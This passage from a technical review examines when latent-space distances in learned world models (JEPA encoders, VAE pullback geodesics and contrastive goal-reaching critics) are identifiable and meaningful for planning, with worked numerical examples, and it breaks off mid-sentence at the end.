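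Once every coordinate is linear, requiring the latents to have variance one in every direction rules out $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and leaves only rotations. The swirl meets this requirement because it preserves the Gaussian. It fails because it turns the two views through different angles whenever they lie at different distances from the origin, which generally moves their latents apart. Klindt and colleagues used the same swirl as the unknown map in one of their two-dimensional tests, and the trained encoder undid it.

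They also raised the number of hidden variables to 4,096. $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 it fell to 0.66 with batches of 256 but returned to 0.999 with batches of 1,024. These tests used an encoder whose architecture matched the inverse of the unknown map, so the results show that training can reach the optimum at scale when the network can easily express it. The two-dimensional tests with an ordinary network are more informative about distances. In their best settings, the squared stretch factors still deviated from 1 by roughly 0.15. With squared factors of 1.15 and 0.85, the fitted linear map could reverse the order of two distances only if they were within about 16% of each other.

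The theorem does not cover models with a learned predictor, such as LeWorldModel. In a test with eight hidden variables, adding a predictor barely changed $R^2$, which was 0.989 without one, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. But Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that an expressive predictor could absorb a nonlinear distortion, as in the swirl construction.

### Why the hidden state has to be Gaussian

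The converse theorem covers a wider class of environments, in which the hidden variables are independent, both views have the same distribution, and each variable changes by a function of its own value plus independent noise. Suppose the regularizer only whitens the latents, making them uncorrelated with variance one. If every encoder that minimizes the loss is linear, the hidden state must be Gaussian.

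The proof uses the fact that alignment favours the functions of the hidden state that change most slowly. For a variable with density $p$ and noise of constant strength $K$, treated as a process in continuous time, such a function $\varphi$ satisfies

$$K\varphi''+K(\log p)'\varphi'=-\lambda\varphi$$

for some positive $\lambda$. Put in the linear function $\varphi(z)=z$. The second derivative vanishes, which leaves $(\log p)'=-\lambda z/K$, and integrating gives $\log p=-\lambda z^2/(2K)$ plus a constant. That is a Gaussian. For other densities the slowest function is still monotonic, but it is curved, so it preserves the order of values along a variable and changes the spacing between them.

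A Gaussian hidden state is not sufficient, however. If the environment flips the sign of every value between −1 and 1 before shrinking it and adding noise, the distribution stays Gaussian but the Hermite argument no longer applies. (A continuous process with constant noise cannot do this over a short interval.)

The more worrying condition for robotics is that all hidden variables must change at similar speeds. If a slow variable has a correlation of 0.99 between views and a fast one 0.95, the quadratic polynomial of the slow variable has a correlation of $0.99^2\approx0.98$. The encoder therefore gets a lower alignment loss by encoding a nonlinear function of the slow variable than by encoding the fast one. Klindt and colleagues derived that the fastest variable may decorrelate at most twice as fast as the slowest, and they observed this substitution in experiments that exceeded the limit.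 Video of a gripper that moves often and a puck that mostly lies still could easily exceed it too.

An alternative proof in the paper's appendix weakens the converse considerably. If the encoder is smooth and invertible, the two views differ by very little noise, and the latents must have exactly the same distribution as the hidden state, then every minimizer preserves distances, whatever that distribution is. The Gaussian is therefore unique only when the latents are required to be whitened and nothing more. But to use the alternative result, a designer has to know how the hidden state is distributed.

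*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves, without the Gaussian assumption, that sufficiently varied actions let a JEPA separate the individual hidden variables, up to their order and an invertible one-dimensional map of each. Such a map can stretch any part of an axis, so the result does not fix distances.

### When training stops short of the optimum

No real encoder reaches the minimum exactly. Let $\delta$ be the excess alignment loss and $\varepsilon$ the deviation of the latents' covariance matrix from the identity. With $D=\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$, Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation $Q$ satisfies

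$$\mathbb E\,\|h(z)-Qz\|^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2.$$

The first term limits the nonlinear part of the encoder and the second limits how far its linear part can be from a rotation. Their simulations stayed within the bound except for a couple of runs with errors near zero, exceptions they attribute to sampling noise.

How useful this bound is depends on the dimension. If whitening is perfect and the loss exceeds its minimum by 5%, then $D=0.05N/\rho$. With $\rho=0.95$ and two hidden variables, the bound is about 0.12, or 6% of their total variance of 2. With 192 variables, the number of coordinates in LeWorldModel's latent, it is about 112, or 58% of the total variance. If the loss exceeds its minimum by only 1%, the bound for 192 variables falls to about 3% of the total variance. Actual errors may be much smaller than these upper limits. But the limits apply to the average error over the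 training distribution, so errors can still be large in states that the data rarely include, and a goal may well be one of those states.

Distances also depend on whether the encoder has as many coordinates as there are hidden variables, a number it is not given. In tests with eight hidden variables, encoders with fewer than eight coordinates kept some directions of the hidden state and dropped the rest, so the dropped directions had no effect on distance. With more than eight, linear recovery stayed high, but the theorem does not determine what the extra coordinates contain, and they still count toward Euclidean distance.

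### Planning in the recovered space

If $h(z)=Qz$, latent distances equal distances between hidden states, so every plan has the same cost in both spaces and the best plan is the same. The planning theorem of Klindt and colleagues extends this to costs summed over several steps and to random transitions, provided that rotating the state and goal together leaves the cost unchanged. Requiring both encoders to satisfy the LeJEPA optimum rules out the construction in which two exact world models lead to different plans, because the stretched encoder does not meet this requirement.

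The result assumes a correct model of how actions change the latent. Klindt and colleagues prove that the encoder does not make this model harder to learn, but they do not prove that training will produce it.

The theorem also does not apply to the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2 uses for planning, because a rotation can change L1 distances. If two plans miss the goal by $(3,3)$ and $(0,5)$, their L1 distances from it are 6 and 5, so the planner picks the second. After a 45-degree rotation the distances are about 4.2 and 7.1, and the planner picks the first. One way to remove the leftover rotation afterwards is to search, as *DSReg* does, for the rotation that makes each observed variable depend on as few latent coordinates as possible. *DSReg* proves that this recovers the hidden variables up to order and sign if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects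 do not cancel. Changing the order or sign of the coordinates does not change L1 distances, so under these further conditions they would be fixed too.

### The Reacher test

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of Reacher, a simulated arm whose state is two joint angles. In one condition they drew the angles from a Gaussian and paired them by the formula for $z'$. In the other they took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm. Both conditions used the same rendering.

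With Gaussian samples, the $R^2$ for predicting the latent from a linear function of the joint angles rose from 0.67 at $\rho=0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho=0.99$. With the policy's trajectories, it never exceeded about 0.5, whatever the gap between paired frames. Predicting the angles from the latent worked better, with $R^2$ reaching 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other at a gap of eight frames. So the angles were largely present in the latent, but a linear function of them left about half of the latent's variance unexplained, and that half contributes to every distance a planner computes.

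Several assumptions failed, since the angles were not Gaussian, wrapped around at the joint limits, and changed at different speeds. At a gap of two frames, the reported correlations were 0.999 for the first joint and 0.996 for the second, so the second decorrelated roughly four times as fast, and a linear readout recovered almost none of its angle ($R^2$ of 0.01). At sixteen frames, the correlations were 0.981 and 0.963, so the second joint decorrelated just under twice as fast, and its $R^2$ was 0.87. This is what we would expect from the speed limit, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of speed from that of the other violations.

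To measure the effect on control, the researchers chose 30 pairs of start and goal poses, drew a straight line between their latents, and looked up the nearest real pose for each point on the line. They then divided the length of the resulting path in joint space by the length of the shortest one. For the encoder trained on Gaussian samples, this ratio was statistically indistinguishable from that of a straight path between the true angles, while the encoder trained on trajectories produced longer paths. Across all their encoders, the ratio fell as $R^2$ rose. No planner searched over actions, so the test evaluates the shape of the latent space rather than the success of a full system. Drawing joint angles from a Gaussian also requires direct control over the state that the encoder should recover from images.

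### Latent spaces that curve

*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to hidden states on curved surfaces such as spheres and tori. A torus has one circle for each angle, so joint angles of 179 and −179 degrees, which describe almost the same pose, are close together on it, although they are far apart on a number line. Partners come from a random walk that stays on the surface, and the regularizer pushes the latents toward a chosen distribution on the same surface. Every minimizer is a rotation or reflection that maps the surface onto itself if the hidden state has this distribution and its slowest functions are the coordinates of the space around the surface, with no nonlinear function equally slow. Uniform distributions on spheres and on tori with equal radii meet these conditions, so the Gaussian is unique only among distributions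 on flat hidden spaces.

The error bound is tighter on the sphere. The lowest-order nonlinear features have a correlation of $\rho^2$ between views in the Gaussian case, but $\rho^3$ on a sphere in three dimensions. At $\rho=0.95$, these correlations are 0.048 and 0.093 below the linear coordinates' correlation of $\rho$, so the same excess loss allows about half as much nonlinear error on the sphere. This advantage disappears as the dimension grows.

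Nicollier and colleagues also trained encoders on a Reacher arm with uniformly distributed angles. A Gaussian target gave an $R^2$ of 0.493 for recovering the state. A torus target gave 0.996 in five of ten runs and averaged 0.597 in the other five. A user without access to the true angles could have recognized the worse runs by their higher alignment loss.

The contrast overstates how much the wrong geometry lowers the score. The state on the torus has four coordinates, a sine and a cosine for each angle, while the Gaussian latent had only two. Two numbers can linearly account for at most half the variance of four uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, so 0.493 is almost the best score the Gaussian latent could get. A 128-dimensional product of two spheres gives a fairer comparison, because there the Gaussian latent had enough coordinates to hold the full state. The gap was still substantial,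 with the matched target reaching 0.967 and the Gaussian one 0.795.

With curved targets, the distance also depends on which surface the designer chooses. On the torus, latent distance is measured in a straight line through the surrounding space, so a half turn of a joint on a circle of radius one gives a distance of 2, while the arc is 3.14 long.

### Metres, radians and the spread of the data

Even where every assumption holds, the recovered distance is not in physical units. The Gaussian theorem gives each hidden variable a variance of one, and *DSReg* makes explicit that both the hidden state and the latent are standardized. A physical quantity $q_i$ with standard deviation $s_i$ in the training data therefore enters the theorem as $q_i/s_i$ (after subtracting its mean), and the distance that training fixes is

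$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\Delta q_i}{s_i}\right)^2},$$

where $\Delta q_i$ is the physical error in that quantity.

Suppose that the standard deviations in the data are 1 m for an object's position and 0.05 rad, about three degrees, for the gripper's angle. A position error of 1 m and an angle error of 0.05 rad then both count as a distance of 1. If the gripper's angle varies ten times as much in new data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 rad, the same angle error counts as a distance of 0.1. In a planner that squares the distance, as LeWorldModel's does, the error's contribution falls to a hundredth of what it was.

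This can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose one plan leaves the object 0.5 m from its target with the gripper angle exactly right, and another places the object perfectly but leaves the gripper 0.04 rad off. With the first dataset, the distances are 0.5 and 0.8, so the planner chooses the first plan and leaves the object half a metre away, while with the second dataset they are 0.5 and 0.08, so it chooses the second plan and places the object correctly. Both encoders can be perfect by the theorem's standard. Whitening rules out an unequal stretch for any one dataset, but changing the dataset reintroduces it.

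The same rule applies to combinations of variables. If the gripper stays within about a centimetre of the object throughout the data while both range over a metre, the gap between them is a hidden variable with a very small spread. Widening that gap by a centimetre adds as much latent distance as moving both a metre. A lamp whose brightness varies independently of the robot also gets a variance of one, so its brightness has the same weight as the object's position.

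Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration that resembles a random walk of equal strength in every direction. That would keep the data close to the theorem's conditions, but "equal strength" is undefined until someone decides how many radians of gripper movement correspond to a metre of object movement.

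## The case for measuring distance along the decoded data

If a model has a decoder, the designer can instead leave the latent coordinates as training produced them and measure each latent step by how much it changes the decoded image. This method places no conditions on the environment's dynamics. If a second encoder stretches the latent space, its decoder has to undo the stretch, so the corresponding step changes the image by the same amount.

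### Measuring a latent step in pixels

Let $f$ be the decoder, which turns a latent $z$ into an image. Its Jacobian $J(z)$ is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. A small step $\Delta$ changes the image by about $J(z)\Delta$, so the squared pixel distance it covers is

$$\|f(z+\Delta)-f(z)\|^2\approx\Delta^\top G(z)\,\Delta,\qquad G(z)=J(z)^\top J(z).$$

The matrix $G(z)$ is the pullback metric. For Euclidean distance it would be the identity matrix everywhere, but in general it differs from one latent to the next. Adding up small steps gives the length of a latent curve $\gamma(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1:

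$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top G(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt.$$

The geodesic distance between two latents is the length of the shortest curve that joins them.

Decoding the points along a latent curve gives a series of images, like the frames of a film. The curve's length is the sum of the pixel distances between consecutive frames. Ordinary pixel distance between two images is the length of a cross-fade, in which a puck fades out in one place while it fades in at another. A decoder that draws only single, solid pucks cannot produce those frames, so along the shortest latent curve the puck has to slide across the table.

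To see why the choice of latent coordinates drops out, suppose that an image is a single number. One model has the decoder $f(z)=z$ and another has $f(w)=w^2$, with $w$ positive. The images 1, 2.25 and 4 then lie at $z=1$, 2.25 and 4 in the first model and at $w=1$, 1.5 and 2 in the second. In Euclidean terms the first model puts the middle image nearer to 1 than to 4, with gaps of 1.25 and 1.75, while the second puts it exactly halfway, with gaps of 0.5 and 0.5. The Jacobian of the second decoder is $2w$, so its pullback lengths are

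$$\int_1^{1.5}2w\,dw=1.25,\qquad\int_{1.5}^{2}2w\,dw=1.75.$$

The first decoder has a Jacobian of 1 and gives the same two lengths. The argument works for any smooth invertible map $T$. If a model has latents $T(z)$ and the decoder $f\circ T^{-1}$, every curve decodes to the same film as its image under $T$, so the two curves have the same length. Hauberg, whose swirl showed that a VAE's Euclidean distances are not unique, recommends the pullback metric for this reason.

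### The identifiability theorem

In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota and colleagues turn the invariance into a theorem. They compare two models that assign the same probabilities to the data, under these assumptions:

- The decoders are smooth, and the latent space is compact (closed and bounded).
- Each decoder is injective, so no two latents decode to the same image.
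- The Jacobian has full column rank, so every small latent step changes the image.
- Both decoders produce exactly the same set of images.

We can then map the first latent space to the second by decoding a latent with the first decoder and applying the inverse of the second. This map preserves the length of every curve, so geodesic distances, angles and volumes are the same in both models. The result requires no labelled data or changes to training, because a designer can compute $G$ from a finished decoder.

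The theorem depends most on the last assumption. Two networks trained on the same finite data will produce slightly different images, and the theorem does not bound how much their distances then differ. Syrota and colleagues did, however, find geodesic distances more stable than Euclidean ones across 30 retrained models. They worry most about injectivity, which normalizing flows and diffusion models satisfy but an ordinary VAE may not. If two latents decode to the same picture of the goal, the distance to the goal can depend on which one the encoder outputs. The assumption about the Jacobian's rank is easier to handle because one can check it after training.

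Identifiability alone is also a weak requirement. Syrota and colleagues point out that a rule assigning distance 1 to any two different latents is identifiable too. Used as a reward, that distance would give the agent no guidance until it reached the goal. Whether geodesic distance is useful therefore depends on what pixel change measures, which the theorem does not cover.

### When Euclidean distance would do

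Euclidean latent distance takes far less compute than geodesic distance, but the two can be equal, up to a constant factor, only if $G(z)$ is the same multiple of the identity at every latent. A surface's curvature depends on how $G$ varies, so a constant $G$ means no curvature. This is why Syrota and colleagues set the condition that the decoded surface be flat. The surface of a globe is curved, so every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances.

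The Gaussian theorem of Klindt and colleagues does not require this condition, because it relates latent distance to the statistics of the hidden state rather than to pixel lengths. If the images form a curved surface, Euclidean latent distance can match distance between hidden states or pixel length along the surface, but not both.

Real decoders may be flatter than expected. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on photographs of faces and house numbers, so straight latent lines were close to geodesics. In another VAE trained on faces, Syrota and colleagues saw little difference between the images along the two kinds of path, but the distances differed significantly. The example with $w^2$ shows how this can happen. Only one path connects two points on a line, so the straight line and the geodesic coincide, but the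 image that is nearer by Euclidean length is farther by geodesic length.

### Computing a geodesic

A curve has the same length whether a point travels along it steadily or in jerks, so minimizing length does not determine a unique $\gamma(t)$. Programs therefore usually minimize the curve's energy, the integral of its squared speed. A curve of minimal energy has constant speed and is also as short as possible. In practice one can place intermediate latents $z_1,\dots,z_{T-1}$ between fixed endpoints $z_0$ and $z_T$, and adjust them to minimize

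$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\|f(z_{i+1})-f(z_i)\|^2.$$

With the decoder $w^2$, endpoints at $w=1$ and $w=2$, and one intermediate point, the sum of squared distances between consecutive decoded points is $(w^2-1)^2+(4-w^2)^2$. It is smallest at $w^2=2.5$, or $w\approx1.58$, which is halfway between the decoded endpoints rather than the latent ones. Syrota and colleagues describe the path by a spline, a smooth curve with a few adjustable parameters, and optimize those parameters. Solving a system of differential equations instead requires derivatives of the Jacobian and much more computation.

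Even the method that needs less computation solves an optimization problem for every distance. Syrota and colleagues argue that this computation is worthwhile in scientific data analysis. It is harder to justify in a planner like LeWorldModel's, which may compare 9,000 candidate sequences for a single plan.

Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf (2021), in *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric*, propose a faster substitute that avoids the Jacobian. They learn a probability density over latents and multiply the identity matrix by a number inversely proportional to that density, so shortest paths tend to pass through regions with many data points. This substitute loses the exact invariance. In the one-number example, suppose the images are spread evenly between 1 and 4. The density over $z$ is constant, and the image 2.25 is nearer to 1. The density over $w$ is proportional to $w$,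 so a step of a given size in $w$ is shorter under this metric near $w=2$ than near $w=1$, and the same image is nearer to 4.

### Gaps in the data

The decoder determines lengths everywhere in latent space, including regions where it has seen no data. Hauberg tested this with points on a circle, embedded in 1,000 dimensions with some noise. The latents also formed a circle, in two dimensions, so the correct shortest paths were arcs. A decoder that levelled off to a constant away from the data had a $G$ close to zero there. Crossing such a region adds almost no length, so the computed paths left the circle and went through it. A decoder that extrapolated linearly gave nearly straight paths across the empty middle of the circle. Hauberg's analysis shows that even unlimited noise-free data would not fix this, because the error lies where there are no data.

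For a robot, the hole might come from a post in the middle of the table. The puck lies somewhere around the post in every recorded image, but the shortest latent path may go straight through the post.

The remedy is to make distances long where the decoder is uncertain. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, start from a VAE whose decoder outputs a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every pixel. Let $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ be the Jacobians of these two outputs. Averaging the pullback metric over the decoder's noise gives a matrix $\bar G$ under which a small step $\Delta$ has the squared length

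$$\Delta^\top\bar G(z)\,\Delta=\|J_\mu(z)\Delta\|^2+\|J_\sigma(z)\Delta\|^2.$$

If $\sigma$ increases with distance from the data, the added term lengthens any path that leaves the data. The term depends on how fast $\sigma$ changes rather than on its size, so a constant $\sigma$ contributes nothing. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that public VAE code commonly fixed $\sigma$ at one. Modelling $\sigma$ with an ordinary neural network does not help much either, because the network's output far from the data is arbitrary. In Hauberg's circle test, such a network still gave almost straight paths.

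Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg therefore use a network that forces $\sigma$ to increase with distance from the centres of clusters of latents, and the paths then followed the circle. They also grouped handwritten digits with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. Geodesic distance raised the score from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for the harder set 5, 6 and 9. Digits are a favourable case for a metric based on pixels because each image contains only the digit.

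Their remedy brings back some of the original problem because the distance from a latent to a cluster centre is Euclidean, so refitting $\sigma$ after a swirl could change the shortest paths across a gap. Syrota and colleagues instead train eight decoders and measure uncertainty by how much the decoders disagree, which relies less directly on latent distance. Neither method can distinguish a gap caused by a post from a part of the table where the robot never pushed the puck.

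A step's length under the averaged metric $\bar G$ approximates its average length, $\mathbb E\sqrt{\Delta^\top G\Delta}$. It is the square root of an average, so it is at least as large as the average length. In *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry*, Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues (2022) use the average length directly. This length defines a Finsler metric, a generalization in which the points at equal small distance from a latent need not form an ellipse. They prove that, for Gaussian-process decoders, the two metrics converge at a rate of $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of observed dimensions. The proof does not cover VAEs, whose pixel noise isn't smooth from one latent to the next, but with thousands of pixels the distinction probably matters little.

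### Uses in control

Control research has used these metrics mainly to keep a system close to familiar states. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions. It pulls a metric back through a learned latent model and penalizes the agent where the model's error is high. Pouplin and colleagues mention two applications in robotics. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues used a VAE's pullback metric for safe movement through a space of motion patterns, and Scannell and colleagues steered a quadrotor along geodesics of a Gaussian-process model.

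These applications only require the metric to be large in regions that paths should avoid. A goal-reaching reward also requires the lengths of whole paths to rank states by how close they are to completing the task. RIG's VAE has a decoder, so one could replace RIG's Euclidean reward with the negative geodesic distance. You et al. measure distance to a goal along the data, but they use shortest paths on a graph of latents, without a decoder.

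### The observation metric decides

The main objection to geodesic distance is that it replaces an arbitrary choice of latent coordinates with a questionable choice of observation metric. For example, suppose the metric is pixel distance, and a robot arm appears as a square of 20 by 20 pixels and an object as a square of 3 by 3, both differing from the background by one unit of brightness. If the arm moves to a spot that doesn't overlap its old one, it uncovers 400 pixels and covers another 400, so 800 pixels change. The same kind of move by the object changes 18 pixels. The pixel distances are $\sqrt{800}\approx28.3$ and $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$, so the arm's move counts for roughly 6.7 times as much as the object's.

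Measuring along the decoded data reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. When the arm slides sideways by one pixel, only a column of 20 pixels on each side changes, so the step has length $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. The same step for the object has length $\sqrt6\approx2.4$, so the arm now counts for 2.6 times as much per pixel of travel. These lengths add up along the path, so an object 50 cm from its target measures as further away than one 2 cm away. Ordinary pixel distance stops growing once the object and its target no longer overlap. The remaining imbalance can still mislead a planner. Suppose one plan puts the object in place and leaves the arm 10 pixels off, while another puts the arm in place and leaves the object 25 pixels off. The geodesic distances are about 63 and 61, so a planner would choose the plan that misplaces the object.

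In the Gaussian theory, the weight of the gripper's angle depended on how much the angle varied in the training data. With geodesic distance, the weights depend on size and contrast in the decoded images, and the spread of the data doesn't matter as long as the decoder produces the same images. An object nearly the same colour as the table gets almost no weight, while a shadow that follows the arm adds to the arm's weight. If the decoder leaves the object out of its images, moving it adds nothing to the distance.

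Syrota and colleagues raise the objection themselves, asking whether they have merely swapped one hard problem for another. They answer that most data come with units of measurement, which make it easier to choose a suitable metric, and that stating the choice openly makes an analysis more transparent. They add that their method uses the observation metric only for infinitesimal steps. The arithmetic above supports this last point, since small steps lowered the arm's advantage from 6.7 to 2.6. The appeal to units is convincing for joint angles or chemical concentrations but much less so for images, because pixels measure brightness, while someone who wants a puck moved cares about centimetres.

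### Replacing pixels with features

Nothing in the construction requires pixel distance. If a matrix $G_X(x)$ measures small changes around an image $x$, the pullback metric becomes

$$G(z)=J(z)^\top G_X(f(z))\,J(z),$$

and the invariance holds as before. A designer who knows which pixels show the puck could give them more weight, which means supplying information about the task.

The information-geometry variant derives the metric from the decoder's probabilities. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2022) measures a small latent step by the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the distributions over observations before and after it. This extends geodesics to decoders of categories, counts and other data for which the mean-and-noise formula fails. For Gaussian pixels with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\|\mu(z_1)-\mu(z_2)\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$,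 which is squared pixel distance up to a constant factor. If the decoder learns a separate $\sigma$ for each pixel, changes in a flickering background count for less than equal changes in a steady one. The designer now chooses the form of the decoder's distribution instead of the metric, and Arvanitidis and colleagues acknowledge that this can be seen as a modelling decision.

In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compare distances based on pixels with distances based on the features of image classifiers. They want to find the smallest meaningful change to an image that would make a classifier change its answer, for example from "cat" to "dog". They argue that pixel distance matches human perception poorly, and that an ordinary classifier's features can shift a lot under changes people don't notice. They therefore use a classifier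 trained to resist such changes, and sum the squared changes in its features over several layers. In their example images, paths based on pixels passed through incoherent blends of the two pictures. Paths based on ordinary features were better but still showed fading and sudden jumps, while those based on the robust features were smooth.

Their measurements also show that which method stays closer to the original can depend on the metric. On animal photographs, an older method that penalizes pixel distance made changes averaging 0.73 in pixel distance and 2.70 in robust-feature distance. The method of Zaher and colleagues averaged 1.14 and 0.31, with a separate network supplying the features for evaluation. The tests covered animals, faces and plant leaves. They do not show that robust features capture a puck's position, and training a network to name what is in a picture does little to make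 it encode exactly where the object is.

### Encoders without a decoder

A JEPA has no decoder, but a designer can train one afterwards on the frozen latents. Geodesic distances measured through this decoder don't depend on how the JEPA stretched its latent space, but they again weight changes by how much they alter the pixels, which a JEPA avoids by not reconstructing images. The new decoder also cannot recover details that the encoder has dropped.

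Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, faced the same problem with language models, whose internal activations lack a suitable decoder. They trained an ensemble of VAEs to reconstruct the activations and pulled back the Euclidean distance between activations. For many pairs, the ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance in the VAE's latent space was far above 1, which they take as evidence of curvature. But a flat surface could also give a constant ratio of 5, because the scale of a VAE's latents carries no information about curvature. The variation in the ratio is better evidence that Euclidean distance is misleading, though uneven coordinates on a flat surface could produce it too.

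If the method were applied to a JEPA, it would measure distance along the surface that the latents form instead of straight across it. But the observation metric would be Euclidean distance between the JEPA's latents. If another JEPA predicted equally well but its latents were stretched by $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the VAE would learn to reconstruct the stretched latents, and the geodesic distances would change.

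## What inner products of contrastive goal-reaching representations estimate

Geodesic distance takes its meaning from an observation metric, which the designer has to choose. A contrastive critic can take its meaning from time instead, because its training pairs come from the order of events in recorded behaviour. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the critic's first encoder the action as well as the current state, so the score is

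$$f(s,a,g)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g).$$

In a true pair, the goal $g$ is a state that the agent reached $k$ steps after $s$ in the same recording, where $k$ is drawn with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Because the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, later states are drawn less often. In a random pair, the goal can come from anywhere in the data. While the critic learns to tell true pairs from random ones, the policy learns to choose the action that the critic scores highest for its goal. The method needs no reward function or hand-made distance.

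### The optimum of the critic

Drawing goals in this way samples from the discounted occupancy, the probability of finding the agent in a state at a random future time, with later times weighted less:

$$p(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,P(s_k=g\mid s_0=s,a_0=a).$$

Let $p(g)$ be the overall frequency of $g$ among the future states drawn from the data, whatever the starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues mainly use binary noise-contrastive estimation. This loss converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ and treats it as the probability that the pair is true. For one combination of $s$, $a$ and $g$, training maximizes

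$$p(g\mid s,a)\log\sigma(f)+p(g)\log\big(1-\sigma(f)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $p(g\mid s,a)\,(1-\sigma(f))=p(g)\,\sigma(f)$. Since $\sigma(f)/(1-\sigma(f))=e^f$, the best score is

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

A score of zero means the agent is as likely to be found at $g$ after this action as after a random moment in the data, and a score of 3 means it is about 20 times as likely. The occupancy is also a value function in the reinforcement learning sense. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if each step earns a reward of $1-\gamma$ times the probability that the next state is $g$, the expected discounted sum of these rewards equals the occupancy. The critic therefore learns the logarithm of a value function, minus $\log p(g)$.

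A trained critic only approximates this optimum. Most of the experiments use vectors of 64 numbers, whose inner products can reproduce a table of log ratios only if its rank is at most 64.

### Which terms a loss leaves free

The binary loss determines a unique optimal score for each combination of a state–action pair and a goal. The published code compares each of the 256 state–action pairs in a batch with all 256 goals, which gives 255 random combinations for every true one. This imbalance lowers every optimal score by $\log 255\approx5.5$, so the rankings do not change.

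InfoNCE, in which the critic picks the true goal for a state–action pair from several candidates, leaves more open. Adding the same number to all the scores of that pair multiplies the numerator and denominator in the loss by the same factor, so the optimum is

$$f(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}-\log c(s,a),$$

where $c$ can be any positive function. Suppose that two actions have log ratios of 4.0 and 3.9 for a goal. Raising every score of the second action by 1 costs nothing in the loss, and the policy would then choose the worse action. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls $c$ toward 1. With this penalty, the InfoNCE version beat the binary one on three of their tasks.

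Another remedy is to measure the free term. Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, show that the average of $e^f$ over random goals is $1/c(s,a)$ at the optimum, so dividing $e^f$ by this average gives the true ratio. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, remove most of the freedom during training by adding a mirror-image loss, in which the critic picks the true state–action pair for a goal. That loss alone would leave free a term that depends only on the goal. With both losses, the free term can depend on neither the state–action pair nor the goal, so it must be constant.

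| Loss | What it leaves free | Ranks actions for one goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | nothing | yes |
| InfoNCE, picking the goal | a term in the state and action | only with a correction |
| InfoNCE, picking the state and action | a term in the goal | yes |
| Sum of both InfoNCE losses | a constant | yes |

### Why a nearer goal can score lower

Even when the score is fully determined, it contains the term $-\log p(g)$. This term depends only on the goal, so it doesn't affect comparisons of actions or predicted states for a single goal, but it does affect comparisons between goals.

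Suppose an agent with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$ passes through each of two goals exactly once, so that the occupancy of a goal $k$ steps away is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. One goal, a corner 5 steps away, makes up 0.1% of the future states in the data. The other, a doorway 2 steps away, makes up 5%.

| Goal | Steps away | Occupancy | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 5 | 0.059 | 0.001 | log 59.0 ≈ 4.08 |
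| Doorway | 2 | 0.081 | 0.05 | log 1.62 ≈ 0.48 |

The corner is farther away but has a much higher score, because the agent would rarely be there otherwise. The agent is in the doorway fifty times as often, which lowers the doorway's score by $\log 50\approx3.9$ relative to the corner's. Each additional step lowers a goal's score by only $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, so the difference in frequency has the same effect as about 37 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the value in most experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues, it has the same effect as almost 390.

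The problem does not affect a planner that pursues a single goal image. It matters when the agent has to choose between goals, for instance to find the nearest of several acceptable outcomes or to select a waypoint on the way to a distant goal.

### The policy behind the data

The occupancy describes where the agent went after taking an action, given how it behaved in the recorded data. Suppose that turning left can lead to the goal in 3 steps, but the agent reached it only one time in ten. Turning right leads there in 6 steps, and the agent always reached it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the occupancies are $0.1\times0.1\times0.9^3\approx0.0073$ for left and $0.1\times0.9^6\approx0.053$ for right. Turning right scores higher by about 2, the natural log of their ratio, although a competent agent would turn left.

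The recordings in Eysenbach and colleagues' system also mix attempts at many goals. The score therefore measures how often the agent reaches $g$ on average over all these attempts, including those aimed at other goals. Retraining on new behaviour can gradually correct this. They prove that each round of retraining improves the policy, up to a small error, if there are finitely many states and actions, the critic is optimal, and training discards recordings that would have been much more or less likely had the agent aimed for the state it reached. Discarding recordings sometimes hurt performance, so they left this step out of their main experiments.

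Zheng and colleagues instead estimate the occupancy for a policy other than the one that produced the data. They use the fact that the future from $(s,a)$ consists of the next state $s'$ and everything after it:

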